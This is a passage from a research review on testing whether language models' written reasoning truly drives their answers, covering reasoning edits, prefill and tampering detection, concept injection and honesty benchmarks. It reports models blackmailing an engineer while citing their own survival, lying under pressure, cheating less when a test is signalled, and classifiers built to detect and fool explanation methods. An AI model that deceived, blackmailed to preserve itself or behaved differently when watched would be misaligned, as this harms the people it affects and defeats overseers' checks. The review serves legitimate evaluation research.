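The models ignored off-policy sentences about twice as often as on-policy ones, but this can't fully explain the difference in outcomes. In the blackmail scenario, each of the four kinds of sentence changed the immediate plan in roughly two thirds of cases. A changed plan can still lead to blackmail. In one case, after the handwritten sentence "But wait, is this really the right approach?", the model shifted its attention from Kyle's passcode to his affair. On-policy sentences may work better partly because they are more specific. For example, "However,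 that's speculative" refers to the idea just before it, whereas "I'm not sure" doesn't specify what is in doubt.

### Does resampling pick easier cases?

On-policy edits may have their own bias. A model rarely generates text doubting a plan it is very likely to follow, so a tester who relies on the model to generate the doubt may get edits mainly at points where it was already likely to change course.

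Suppose the model's decision is still open at half of the points in its reasoning and settled at the other half. A sentence expressing doubt lowers the chance of blackmail from 60% to 20% at the open points and has no effect at the settled ones. The tester can insert handwritten sentences anywhere, so they lower the rate by 20 percentage points on average. On-policy sentences, which the model generates itself, come almost entirely from the open points, so they lower it by about 40, even though both kinds have the same effect at any given point.

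Macar and colleagues address part of this problem. They first intervened at the five most influential positions in each chain, then found a similar pattern at random positions, so the result does not depend on the choice of positions. They also had an AI agent with access to the model's token probabilities choose sentences to insert. These sentences still had less effect than on-policy ones, which suggests that high probability alone is not enough. Ruling out the bias would require comparing only points where the model produced a suitable sentence of its own, and neither control does this.

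The advantage of on-policy edits also depends on the task. On competition mathematics problems, on-policy sentences had no immediate effect in 32.3% of cases, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones. The researchers suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. The reversal is only partial, because on-policy sentences scored slightly higher on a separate scale of how much the text changed. Still, it shows that a sentence may have no immediate effect on a model even when the model generated it.

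### Steps that come back after deletion

If a tester deletes a step, the model may write it again later. The answer then stays the same, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the step was irrelevant. This can happen even when every word of the new text is on-policy.

Macar and colleagues remove a sentence, let the model continue, and search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is close enough, they remove it too and let the model continue from there. A sentence's *resilience* is the number of rounds before its content stops coming back.

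They then measure a sentence's importance in two ways. The simpler one requires only that the replacement sentence differs from the original, S, while the stricter one requires that nothing like S appears in the rest of the chain:

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(outcome | replacement unlike S) ‖ p(outcome | S present) ]

importance++(S) = D_KL[ p(outcome | nothing like S from that point on) ‖ p(outcome | S present) ]

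D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. For two outcomes that each start at 50%, a divergence of 0.003 corresponds to a shift of about 4 percentage points.

All kinds of sentence in the blackmail scenario looked about equally important under the simpler measure, but planning sentences, such as a proposal to email Kyle about the affair, stood out under the stricter one. Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the stricter measure. They were also the easiest to remove in all four models, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Inserting more of them hardly changed the blackmail rate, even when the inserted sentences were on-policy.

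The stated motive therefore fails the check under natural edits too. A reader of the chain of thought would probably think the model used blackmail because it had written that it must survive, but it used blackmail about as often without those sentences. The researchers think the sentences may be rationalisations. They don't conclude that self-preservation plays no part, because they studied only the text. The model learns of the wipe from the prompt, and this could influence it whether or not it writes about survival.

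### Hints that nudge the reasoning

Macar and colleagues also studied hints that influence an answer without appearing in the reasoning. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions, and gave them to a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, with and without a remark that a professor favours a particular wrong answer. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate at which the model chose that answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

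The researchers then moved the beginning of each chain into a prompt without the hint, first one sentence, then two, and so on, and had the model finish the reasoning 100 times from each point. The more of the chain they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible, and the bias was subtle enough that the model did not immediately reject it. Hinted chains also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to reconsider.

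The researchers call this *nudged reasoning*. On this account, the model reasons its way to the answer, but the hint influences which facts it recalls and whether it goes back to check. This supports Zaman and Srivastava's point that a hint can affect the answer through a chain of thought that never mentions it. However, a justification written for an answer the model had already chosen might also lead a model that never saw the hint to that answer. The transplants show that the hint can influence an answer through the text, but they don't rule out a more direct effect in the original run.

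In a related experiment, Macar and colleagues changed only the name on a résumé and left the model's reasoning unedited. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decided whether to interview candidates for an IT job when the name suggested either a Black woman or a White man. On average, differences in which kinds of sentence appeared in the reasoning accounted for 77.5% of the difference in decisions, and the link was statistically significant for five of eight résumés. The 77.5% figure comes from a regression, so it is weaker evidence of causation than the transplants. Models hardly ever mention such biases, so their reasoning can be misleading about the cause of a decision even when the decision largely depends on that reasoning.

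### Harder tasks and planted errors

Jia and Mu deliberately make unnatural edits to a model's reasoning. In arithmetic problems, they change a number or an operation. In other questions, they confidently assert a wrong answer, rule out the right one, reverse a conclusion, draw a false analogy or contradict a premise. They edit only reasoning chains that led to correct answers, then count how often the model carries the error through to a wrong answer.

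| Task | Gemma's accuracy before editing | Errors followed: Gemma | Errors followed: Llama | Errors followed: DeepSeek-R1 distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 86.5% | 3.9% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| MMLU exam questions | 74.8% | 22.3% | 62.8% | 2.7% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 40.9% | 65.5% | 16.8% |

Gemma and Llama followed planted errors more often on tasks they found harder. The distilled reasoning model followed them less often overall, and its rates did not rise steadily with difficulty.

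These comparisons have a confound, because only the arithmetic problems had edited numbers. Jia and Mu therefore also planted verbal errors in Gemma's school arithmetic and numerical errors in a harder arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard:

| Kind of error | School arithmetic | Harder arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 3.9% | 64.5% |
| Verbal | 6.5% | 18.6% |

In a regression on 28,584 continuations, difficulty accounted for 98.8% of the explained variation and the kind of edit for 0.8%. These figures understate the effect of the kind of edit. In the harder arithmetic task, the failure rate was 46 points higher for numerical errors than for verbal ones, but the regression treats this task as a separate difficulty level and includes only numerical errors there. It can therefore attribute any extra effect of numerical errors to difficulty. When the researchers pooled this task with the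 rest of BIG-Bench Hard, the share for difficulty fell only slightly, to 97.1%.

Comparing subjects within MMLU is cleaner, because they all had the same format and the same kinds of edit. Gemma followed 7.5% of the errors in high-school psychology and 53.7% of those in global facts, although the global facts figure comes from only 54 continuations.

Gemma followed small errors about as often as large ones. In the harder arithmetic task, it followed 68.1% of errors that raised a number by 1 and 64.5% of those that more than doubled it. In school arithmetic, the figures were 6.1% and 8.6%. A number that is off by 1 is a much more plausible slip, so this is evidence against blaming the failures on the strangeness of the number. However, even a small slip may be text that Gemma would rarely write itself.

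Some failures came from the form of the edit. When Jia and Mu planted verbal errors in Llama's school arithmetic, the model wrote nothing further in 97.7% of cases, apparently because it took a sentence stating the answer as the end of the task. Jia and Mu counted these as cases where the model followed the error, but left them out of their main results.

### Recall and reliance on reasoning

*The Reliance Hypothesis* (Resck, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers a more specific explanation than difficulty. It proposes that models rely on written reasoning when they can't just recall the answer. To test this, the researchers gave four small open models the same questions in eight languages, ranging from English to Yoruba, which has far less training text. In one test, they tried to change a single word of the reasoning to its opposite.

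On questions that depend mainly on knowledge, the mistake noticeably lowered the probability of the original answer in 4% of cases in English and 35% in Yoruba. Among those with valid answers in both languages, it changed the answer only in Yoruba 80 times and only in English 9 times. For reasoning questions, most of them mathematical, the counts were 73 and 40. The smaller gap fits the hypothesis, since a model has to work out the answer to a mathematics problem whatever the language.

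The explanation works less well for individual answers. The models were less confident in the languages where they relied more on their reasoning, but within a language, they did not rely on it more for the answers they were less confident in. They also produced valid reasoning and answers for only 35% of the Yoruba questions, and the gap between knowledge and reasoning questions was no longer statistically significant in some stricter analyses. Still, these results and the MMLU subjects both suggest that models often fail to follow an edited step because they can reach the answer another way, which they could still do if the edit were worded more naturally.

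### Ignoring, correcting and the judge

When a model reaches the right answer despite an edit, it may have ignored the edit or corrected it. Jia and Mu used a language model as a judge to sort these cases, and its classifications depended heavily on its instructions. Across four versions, the judge classified between 4.0% and 89.2% of the same 15,336 continuations as ignoring the edit. The share of continuations that followed the error did not change, because Jia and Mu determined it from the final answer.

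Two people then independently labelled 500 continuations. They agreed on 97.4% of cases, and always agreed on whether the model had followed the error. Their shared labels matched the study's on 76.0% of cases when ignoring the error and correcting it counted as different outcomes. Most mismatches were cases labelled as corrections in the study where both people saw no sign that the model had engaged with the error. The instructions that best matched human judgement reserved "correction" for explicit cases, and produced the 89.2% figure.

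Silent recoveries are therefore probably more common, and open corrections rarer, than Jia and Mu's original labels suggest. In a small random sample from BIG-Bench Hard, human readers also found a lower rate of followed errors than the automatic labels did (24% versus 44%). They found rates of 15% for exam questions and 0% for school arithmetic, so the tasks ranked in the same order as under the automatic labels.

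### What unnatural edits are good for

Jia and Mu defend their unnatural edits by arguing that models increasingly receive wrong steps they did not write. These may come from tools, retrieved documents, other AI agents working on part of a task, people who edit the reasoning, or attackers. If such a step changes the answer, it doesn't matter to the user that the model would never have written it.

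This is a good reason to measure how often models follow planted errors, but it doesn't justify treating an ignored error as evidence about steps the model wrote itself. The test also differs from the situations it stands for, because Jia and Mu insert the error into the model's own reasoning, while software usually marks a tool's output as coming from a tool. A model may be more or less sceptical of text that is clearly from elsewhere, and this test doesn't show which.

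### Recovery and doubt in reasoning models

Reasoning models recover from a wide range of disruptions to their reasoning. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open models on mathematics, science and logic problems that all of them could solve. They interrupted each chain at five points, made one of seven changes, and had the model continue eight times:

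- Another model wrote the next step correctly.
- Another model paraphrased the whole chain up to that point.
- Random characters made a step unreadable.
- A paragraph from Wikipedia replaced a step.
- Another model added a wrong step.
- Another model added a false mathematical fact.
- The beginning of a chain about an unrelated topic replaced a step.

In most conditions, the models solved nearly every problem in a majority of the eight continuations. The smallest model did worst, and early interruptions did more harm than late ones.

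Recovery often began with an expression of doubt. In undisturbed reasoning, 15.3% of sentences expressed doubt about what came before. The share rose sharply after most of the changes and returned to normal within about five sentences. After a paragraph about slavery, one model remarked that its problem was about a two-digit number and went back to it. Even a correct step by another model could prompt a "Wait", after which the model checked the step and accepted it. (Whether such reactions show that a model recognises tampering is a separate matter.)

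If the answer is supposed to follow from whatever the chain says, these recoveries are failed checks. But many look like sensible error correction, because the model identifies the problem in its text. Given Jia and Mu's results, we would also expect frequent recovery, since all the problems were within the models' abilities. The study doesn't report how often the model openly identified the planted error when it recovered, so it may sometimes have recovered without mentioning the error.

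The paraphrase lowered accuracy most consistently, even though it was supposed to preserve the meaning. It removed expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same assured style, with only 7.6% of later sentences expressing doubt. It also shortened the reasoning of seven of the nine models. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt helps models catch their mistakes. The comparison with the other changes isn't entirely fair, since the paraphrase rewrote everything up to the interruption and the others affected a single step.

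This complicates one of the original perturbation tests, in which a loss of accuracy after rewording would suggest that the wording carried a hidden code. The loss may instead mean that the new wording left out the habit of checking. Text can also look natural to a reader but differ from the model's own writing in a way that affects the model's answers.

Adding the word "Wait" after each change tests the effect of doubt more directly. On logic problems, it improved recovery by 20.5 percentage points after an early unrelated passage, but by only about one point after wrong steps or false facts. Doubt therefore seems to help most when a model might otherwise stay on the wrong topic.

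### Phrasing an edit as a change of mind

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models respond differently to the same false information depending on how it is phrased. They inserted steps that misstated the answer options of a multiple-choice question, for example by moving each option to the next letter. Some steps continued the reasoning, while others backtracked, as if the model had stopped to revise or check its work.

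A response counted as faithful if the model followed the false step and changed its conclusion to match, or openly corrected the step and kept its conclusion. On difficult science questions, the reasoning model QwQ responded faithfully to 40.4% of relabelled options phrased as continuations and to 68.8% of those phrased as backtracking. All six models did better with backtracking when options were relabelled. The difference was less consistent when the step instead put a mistake into the option the model had chosen. In that test, three of the six models did slightly better with continuations on a set of factual questions.

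The researchers suggest that models sometimes overlook a continuation because they are already following a line of reasoning, while backtracking prompts them to look again. Who had written the surrounding reasoning mattered much less, as the models' average scores were similar for their own reasoning and other models'. Like Macar and colleagues' results with sentences taken from different runs, this suggests that having a different author is not by itself the main cause of failure.

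Xiong and colleagues also replaced the conclusion at the end of the reasoning. On the science questions, a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 adopted 17.4% of the new conclusions when they were unsupported and 42.8% when they were backed by a plausible argument. An eight-billion-parameter model showed the opposite pattern, adopting 41.5% of the unsupported conclusions and 27.2% of the supported ones. For the larger model, the more natural edit made the final answer look much more dependent on the reasoning. But it still rejected most of the conclusions backed by a plausible argument, and QwQ rejected nearly four fifths of them.

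### Contradictions without tampering

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* uses neither edits nor hints. The researchers asked models ordinary comparison questions, then asked them again with the two items reversed. If one river is south of another, the second can't be south of the first, so the two answers should be opposite. They used 4,834 pairs of questions on topics such as locations, release dates and book lengths, and had each model answer every question ten times.

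In one pair of questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It said no in 198 of 200 attempts, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. When the places were reversed, the correct answer was yes, but it said no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one such answer, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each argument might seem acceptable by itself, but together they suggest that the model's stated reasons did not determine its answers.

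The researchers used fairly strict criteria to classify a pair of questions as unfaithful. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to similar questions also had to lean towards yes or no, and the question it got wrong more often had to be the one whose correct answer went against this leaning.

By this standard, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.5% of pairs, Claude 3.5 Haiku on 7.4%, DeepSeek's R1 on 0.37% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 0.14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest rate, 0.04%, or two pairs, when it reasoned at length before answering. Earlier versions of the study reported higher rates, from 3.2% to 19.6%. The rates fell after the researchers removed ambiguous questions, so some of the apparent contradictions had been reasonable answers to unclear questions.

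The remaining contradictions may arise because a question's wording affects which facts a model recalls, and the model then reasons faithfully from different facts. In about half of the unfaithful pairs for a typical model, the only inconsistency was in the facts, such as two release dates for the same film. The researchers suspect that the models choose facts to fit an answer, partly because the models' internal activations contain some information about the bias before the reasoning begins, but this doesn't rule out differences in recall. The clearest cases are the roughly 18% of unfaithful pairs in which the model used the same facts but changed its argument.

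The same study found unsupported steps in correct solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult mathematics competition for university students. For one problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to show that an equation has no whole-number solutions for any exponent of 2 or more. It tried one example with an exponent of 2, which did not satisfy the equation, then wrote that it had carefully examined the constraints and found no solutions. In a separate conversation, the same model judged this step invalid. Models trained to reason at length took such shortcuts less often than ordinary models from the same developers.

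### Which failures remain

Reversing a question tests whether a model applies its stated reasons consistently, while planting an error tests whether it follows text that somebody else wrote. A model could pass either test and fail the other, so the much higher failure rates in edited reasoning, compared with these rates of contradiction, don't show that tampering caused the difference.

Comparisons within the same kind of test are more informative. Inserted sentences had much more influence on decisions about blackmail when the model wrote them itself, and the larger distilled model adopted more conclusions when they came with an argument. Both results suggest that unnatural edits can make reasoning look less important than it is, but resampling may be biased, so the size of the first effect is uncertain.

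Other failures remain under natural conditions. Models still contradict themselves on ordinary questions, though in the best cases this is rare. Names on résumés affect models' decisions, but the models don't mention the names in their reasoning. Removing or adding sentences about self-preservation hardly changes how often models use blackmail, even when the models write the new text.

The evidence is less complete for planted errors on easy problems. Gemma ignored small slips about as often as large ones, and models sometimes ignored their own sentences in mathematics, so natural wording alone probably wouldn't eliminate these failures. But none of these experiments tests how a model responds to its own arithmetic slips. Testing this would require ordinary runs that contain such slips, and a capable model may never make them on easy problems.

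## Whether models notice that they have been interfered with

Testers who edit a reasoning step or an activation usually assume that the model will treat the result as its own. If the model recognises the change, it may drop the altered material, object to it or otherwise behave differently. The check then measures the model's response to tampering instead of the reasoning under test.

In the apple puzzle, for example, the model might go back to 8 because it didn't write the edited step, not because the 7 contradicts the question.

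### Text inserted into a model's answers

Testers often *prefill* a model's response, writing the beginning and having the model continue. One way to do this is to edit a chain of thought and let the model finish it. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can tell prefilled text from their own. They measured *detection*, where the model says when asked that somebody inserted text, and *resistance*, where it moves away from the position the inserted text supports.

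Harmful text would have confused these measures, because a model may reject it without recognising that somebody else wrote it. The researchers therefore used 1,527 harmless choices, such as between indie and blockbuster games. They asked each question in seven ways and kept only those on which the model under test always chose the same option. They then inserted text favouring the other option in one of three places: the start of the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier answer, after which the user asked for a final choice. After the model responded, they asked whether all of its text was genuine and had it reply "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

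Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of the insertions, depending on the place, and never disowned a response that nobody had altered. It often detected an insertion without resisting it, or the reverse:

| Where the testers inserted text | Returned to its usual choice but did not detect the text | Detected the text but went along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 25% | 11% |
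| Start of the answer | 12% | 28% |
| Earlier answer | 28% | 4% |

When a model returns to its usual choice without detecting the inserted text, this looks like a failed check of the reasoning, since the text argues for one option and the model picks the other. The model may have recognized the interference without reporting it, but the evidence mostly suggests that it simply followed its existing preference. The model under test had written the inserted text itself when instructed to argue for a given option. When other models reworded this text, the odds of detection rose by a factor of 4.7 to 22.7 in three Claude models, but resistance hardly changed. Resistance depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's usual choice, which raised the odds of resistance by a factor of 6.5 to 32.4 across the eight models tested. For example, a model that always prefers indie games tends to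 return to them regardless of which model wrote the argument for blockbusters.

Detection also depends heavily on how testers ask. With the most favourable prompting, Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the text inserted into its reasoning. But when Wang and colleagues replaced a turn in an ordinary conversation and asked 14 models to continue, the models almost never objected. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ever did so unprompted. Most checks of written reasoning resemble this case, because the tester doesn't mention tampering.

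A "not me" answer also doesn't always show that a model knows who wrote something. On software tasks, some models were more likely to claim successful work than failed work, and Opus 4.6 disowned most of its own successes. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added to another model's messages. It also disowned 88% of transcripts in which earlier turns attributed to it described serious misbehaviour. The researchers had no transcripts of Opus 4.5 really misbehaving for comparison, so it might have disowned those too.

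### Edits to the chain of thought

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave science, mathematics and general exam questions to four large open models: gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen3 reasoning model. They altered half of the chains of thought, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and warned the models that their reasoning might have been changed.

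| Condition | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Finished trace | Read a complete chain and judge it afterwards | Modestly above 50%, often not significantly |
| Partial trace | Continue from the first half of a chain and note any change while reasoning | Usually no better than with a finished trace, sometimes below 50% |
| Another model's trace | Judge a complete chain that a different model had written | No significant difference from the model's own chains |

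The models often did no better than chance even when the researchers deleted the last half of a chain of reasoning or replaced all of it with another model's work on the same problem. They did best when the edit was a single irrelevant step. When told that someone had inserted such a step, they found it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on one set of exam questions, but they located deleted or paraphrased steps only a few percent of the time. When the inserted step was relevant to the problem but did not follow from the reasoning, they detected it at a rate well below chance. In early experiments without a warning, the models detected changes no better than chance.

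Napa and colleagues conclude that these models can spot oddities in reasoning but have no special knowledge of their own reasoning. This fits the bursts of doubt that von Recum and colleagues saw after their interruptions, since a model can react to a strange passage without attributing it to someone else. It also makes it unlikely that most failed checks on models like these happen because the model noticed tampering. A planted arithmetic slip is relevant to the problem, so it is probably more like the steps the models missed than the irrelevant ones they detected.

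The result may not hold for the strongest proprietary models, whose developers don't let outsiders edit their chains of thought. In the preference tests, several open models hardly ever detected insertions, but the Claude models detected them much more often. A check that works on an open model may therefore not work the same way on a more capable one.

### Comparing the text with a stored intention

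G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, propose that a model detects interference by comparing the text attributed to it with a record of what it had intended to write. They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting". Across 50 attempts, the model kept returning to a few foods, while the version without assistant training varied much more. The researchers infer that the assistant model settles on a topic before it writes its first word.

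They then made the answer begin with "Haggis is" and asked the model to report, after finishing, whether somebody had prefilled the opening. In five subject areas where short prefills reliably triggered detection, it gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 that somebody had.

To find out where this verdict came from, the researchers altered the model's record of the prompt. A language model uses stored vectors, called *keys and values*, to draw on earlier text. They replaced the vectors for the user's prompt with those from "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting", without changing the visible text. The probability of reporting a prefill fell below 0.01 in four areas and to 0.16 in the other. They also ran the experiment in reverse, letting the model choose its own topic without a prefill and then swapping in the vectors from a prompt about something else. In all eight areas tested,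 at least one version of this swap led the model to report a prefill that had not happened.

The swap worked even when it was made after the model had finished its answer, just before it gave its verdict. The model therefore seems to make the comparison when it needs to report, not while it reads the text.

The swapped vectors also record what the user asked for, so the model might instead be checking only whether its answer fits the request. It must be doing more than that, because it flagged haggis, which is a food and fits the original request. But the swap alone can't separate the effect of the request from that of the intention.

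An experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) is useful here because it leaves the request unchanged. Claude Opus 4.1 read a sentence and had to name the word that came to mind, but Lindsey forced its answer to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually called it an accident. Lindsey then added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations on the original sentence, before the forced answer. The model now called the answer intentional more often and invented a reason for thinking of bread. Adding the vector after the forced answer had no such effect. Together, these results are fairly good evidence that models consult something like an earlier intention, at least on simple tasks.

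Models also respond to foreign text in a way they don't report. *Entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and is zero when the model is certain. In models trained as assistants, G. and Lindsey found that entropy was three to four times higher on other text than on the model's own. In the Llama model, entropy was also higher when a prefill departed from the planned topic.

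This effect comes partly from an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was, but the verdict about prefilling doesn't seem to use that signal. When the researchers applied only the part of the swap's effect in the directions for surprise and entropy, the verdict stayed the same, and the remaining part reproduced the whole change. A model can therefore continue text it didn't write with less confidence and still say that the text is its own, so a tester can't rule out interference by asking the model.

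### Anomalies in activations

Lindsey also tested whether models notice changes to their activations, using a form of steering called *concept injection*. The vector for a concept such as "dust" is the model's activation on "Tell me about dust" minus its average activation on similar prompts about other words. Lindsey told the model that researchers can inject thoughts, added the vector, and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model said yes before the injected word had appeared in its answer and also identified the concept. The timing matters because the model could otherwise infer the injection from its own odd text.

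At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. It usually missed weak injections, while strong ones made it ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. The same vectors did not make it answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. When Lindsey gave no warning and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

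Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. They argue that a model can detect an anomaly without identifying it. Depending on the layer, a Qwen model reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of its coherent answers, but named the right concept in only 1.3% to 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had partial information about the concept, we would expect its wrong guesses to be related to it, but they were not.

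Timing supports the same conclusion. When the researchers stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer, it reported injections about as often as before but named the right concept much less often, at least for injections in the later layers. Correct concept names also appeared later in its answers than wrong ones. Lederman and Mahowald think that the model first detects an anomaly, and that the injected vector then makes it more likely to name the concept.

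Researchers dispute how much of this, if any, is detection, because an injection may simply make a model more likely to say yes. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better settings, it said in 29% of cases that it felt as though it had hands. It still said yes more often about its own injections at that setting, which Lederman and Mahowald take as evidence of real detection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) attributes the whole effect in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to a general shift towards "yes". In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reran such experiments on a wide range of models and concluded that these kinds of complications generally undermine the case for introspection, although outsiders can't test the most promising proprietary models.

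Other designs don't ask a yes-or-no question, so a bias towards "yes" can't explain their results. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026), three models had to say which of ten positions in a text had received an injection, and all three were correct more often than the 10% expected from guessing.

Here too, a model may register a change that it doesn't report. In *Latent Introspection*, Kulveit and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model denied injections even though its inner layers carried a clear signal of them, which weakened in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how introspection works in such models raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% and its false alarm rate by only 0.6 percentage points.

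Models can detect steering and still be influenced by it. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained models to detect steering, and the best one identified 95.5% of injected concepts that had not appeared in training. On factual questions, however, steering influenced the models more after this training than before it. Models may also recover from steering without detecting it. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a model that breaks off an answer after irrelevant steering and starts again, but a control with prefilled text indicated that it was mostly responding to what it had already written.

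For most studies that patch activations, the chance that the model notices the interference is a smaller worry than hidden pathways. Concept injections are large. Lederman and Mahowald's main results come from vectors 3.5 to 10 times as long as the differences they were calculated from. A patch within natural variation is much less likely to stand out. The injection experiments also mostly measure what models say about an injection, not whether noticing one changes their answers to other questions. The risk is greatest when the tester asks the model about itself, for example how confident it is, because a sense that something is wrong could affect the answer directly.

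### Passing because the test looks artificial

A system that recognises a test can also pass when it should fail. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that do this deliberately, the ones that appeared earlier as a problem for off-manifold explanations. LIME, like SHAP, explains a decision by altering the input many times and watching the output. The researchers trained a detector to tell altered inputs from real data and used it to switch between two rules:

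e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here e is the finished classifier, f is a biased rule and ψ is a harmless one. In one case, the biased rule labelled criminal defendants as high-risk purely by race, while the harmless rule used a made-up feature unrelated to race. The version of the classifier built to fool LIME agreed with the biased rule on every real defendant the researchers held back for testing, but LIME ranked the made-up feature first for all of them.

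A language model's behaviour can depend on whether it seems to be in a test, even if nobody designed it that way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives a tentative example from a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt also said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Here the prompt announced the test, but a passage that the model obviously didn't write could also reveal it. Wang and colleagues raise this concern about evaluations that begin with misbehaviour written by the tester and check whether the model continues it. A model that doesn't treat the earlier turns as its own may stop, even if it would have continued a plan of its own.

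Recognition can therefore produce false failures and false passes. Suppose a model works out its answers from its written steps, but discards the edited apple step because it recognises the step as foreign. It answers 8 and fails a check it should pass. Suppose another model ignores its own steps, but treats a sentence it didn't write as a correction from the user. It answers 12 and passes when it should fail.

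Asking the model afterwards whether it noticed anything is a poor safeguard, because its report often doesn't match its behaviour. It is safer to remove the cues that reveal the interference. When Slack and colleagues made their detector too weak to tell altered records from real ones, LIME and SHAP again identified race as the most important feature. For written reasoning, the nearest equivalent is an on-policy edit, which should match both the model's style and its intentions. Testers can also insert text that supports the model's usual answer, as Wang and colleagues did. If the model flags or abandons that text too, the reason can't be that it disagrees with the content.

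## When inconsistency is evidence of dishonesty

A failed check may show that a model's stated reasoning did not produce its answer, but the model was dishonest only if it believed that what it stated or implied was false. *The MASK Benchmark* defines a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker wants someone to accept as true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) omits the intention from its definition but requires the model to hold the contrary belief in the same context as the statement.

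If a developer trains a model to claim that the sky is green, the same claim could have three explanations. Training may have changed what the model represents about the sky, in which case the claim is sincere but wrong. Or the model may have learned to produce the words as a reflex, without representing them as true or false. The model is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue while it gives the answer.

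### Comparing a statement with a belief

Each of MASK's roughly 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The tester asks the model about the fact three times in neutral terms. If it is a yes-or-no fact, the tester also asks two indirect questions about it. Separately, the tester gives the model a task that encourages a false statement, such as writing a press release for someone whom the truth would embarrass. Another language model then judges what, if anything, each reply says about the fact.

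MASK counts a statement made under pressure as a lie only if the model's neutral answers agree with each other and the statement contradicts them. If the neutral answers conflict, MASK records that the model has no belief. Evasive replies don't count as lies either.

Ten models available in early 2025 lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. In a larger group of 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest. The researchers also followed up GPT-4o's statements with a question meant to take it out of its role. Its answers about whether it had lied matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of the cases where it had clearly been honest or dishonest.

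### Whether the neutral answer is a belief

An obvious objection is that the neutral answer may be unstable. Suppose a model says "yes" to a question 80% of the time, and pressure makes no difference. The chance of three matching neutral answers followed by the opposite answer under pressure is:

0.8³ × 0.2 + 0.2³ × 0.8 ≈ 0.11

MASK would then record a lie about 11% of the time, even though the pressure had no effect. If the two indirect questions vary in the same way, requiring all five answers to agree reduces that rate to about 7%. A tester could measure the error directly by asking the neutral question once more and scoring the reply as if the model had given it under pressure.

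Repetition doesn't help if the model's belief changes with the context. Cooney and colleagues note that a prompt to play a role may lead a model to sincerely adopt the false claim, at least while it is in that role. MASK's designers tried to prevent this by avoiding obvious fiction and prompts that claim to offer new evidence. In one of the benchmark's six kinds of prompt, described in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the tester states the facts privately in the model's instructions and encourages it to give the user a false account. This largely avoids the problem because the model has the facts when it answers, so the tester doesn't have to ask what it believes.

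MASK also doesn't test for intention. It infers intention from the scenario, because a false statement there would plausibly mislead somebody.

### How much a failed check should count

A failed check is evidence of dishonesty only to the extent that dishonest systems fail it more often than honest ones. The *likelihood ratio* measures this by dividing the failure rate of dishonest systems by that of honest ones.

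Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of systems are dishonest and that dishonest systems fail a check 80% of the time. Out of 2,000 systems, 100 are dishonest and 80 of those fail the check.

If the check uses an unnatural edit and half of the 1,900 honest systems also fail the check, 950 honest systems fail. If it uses a natural edit and only 5% of them fail, 95 do.

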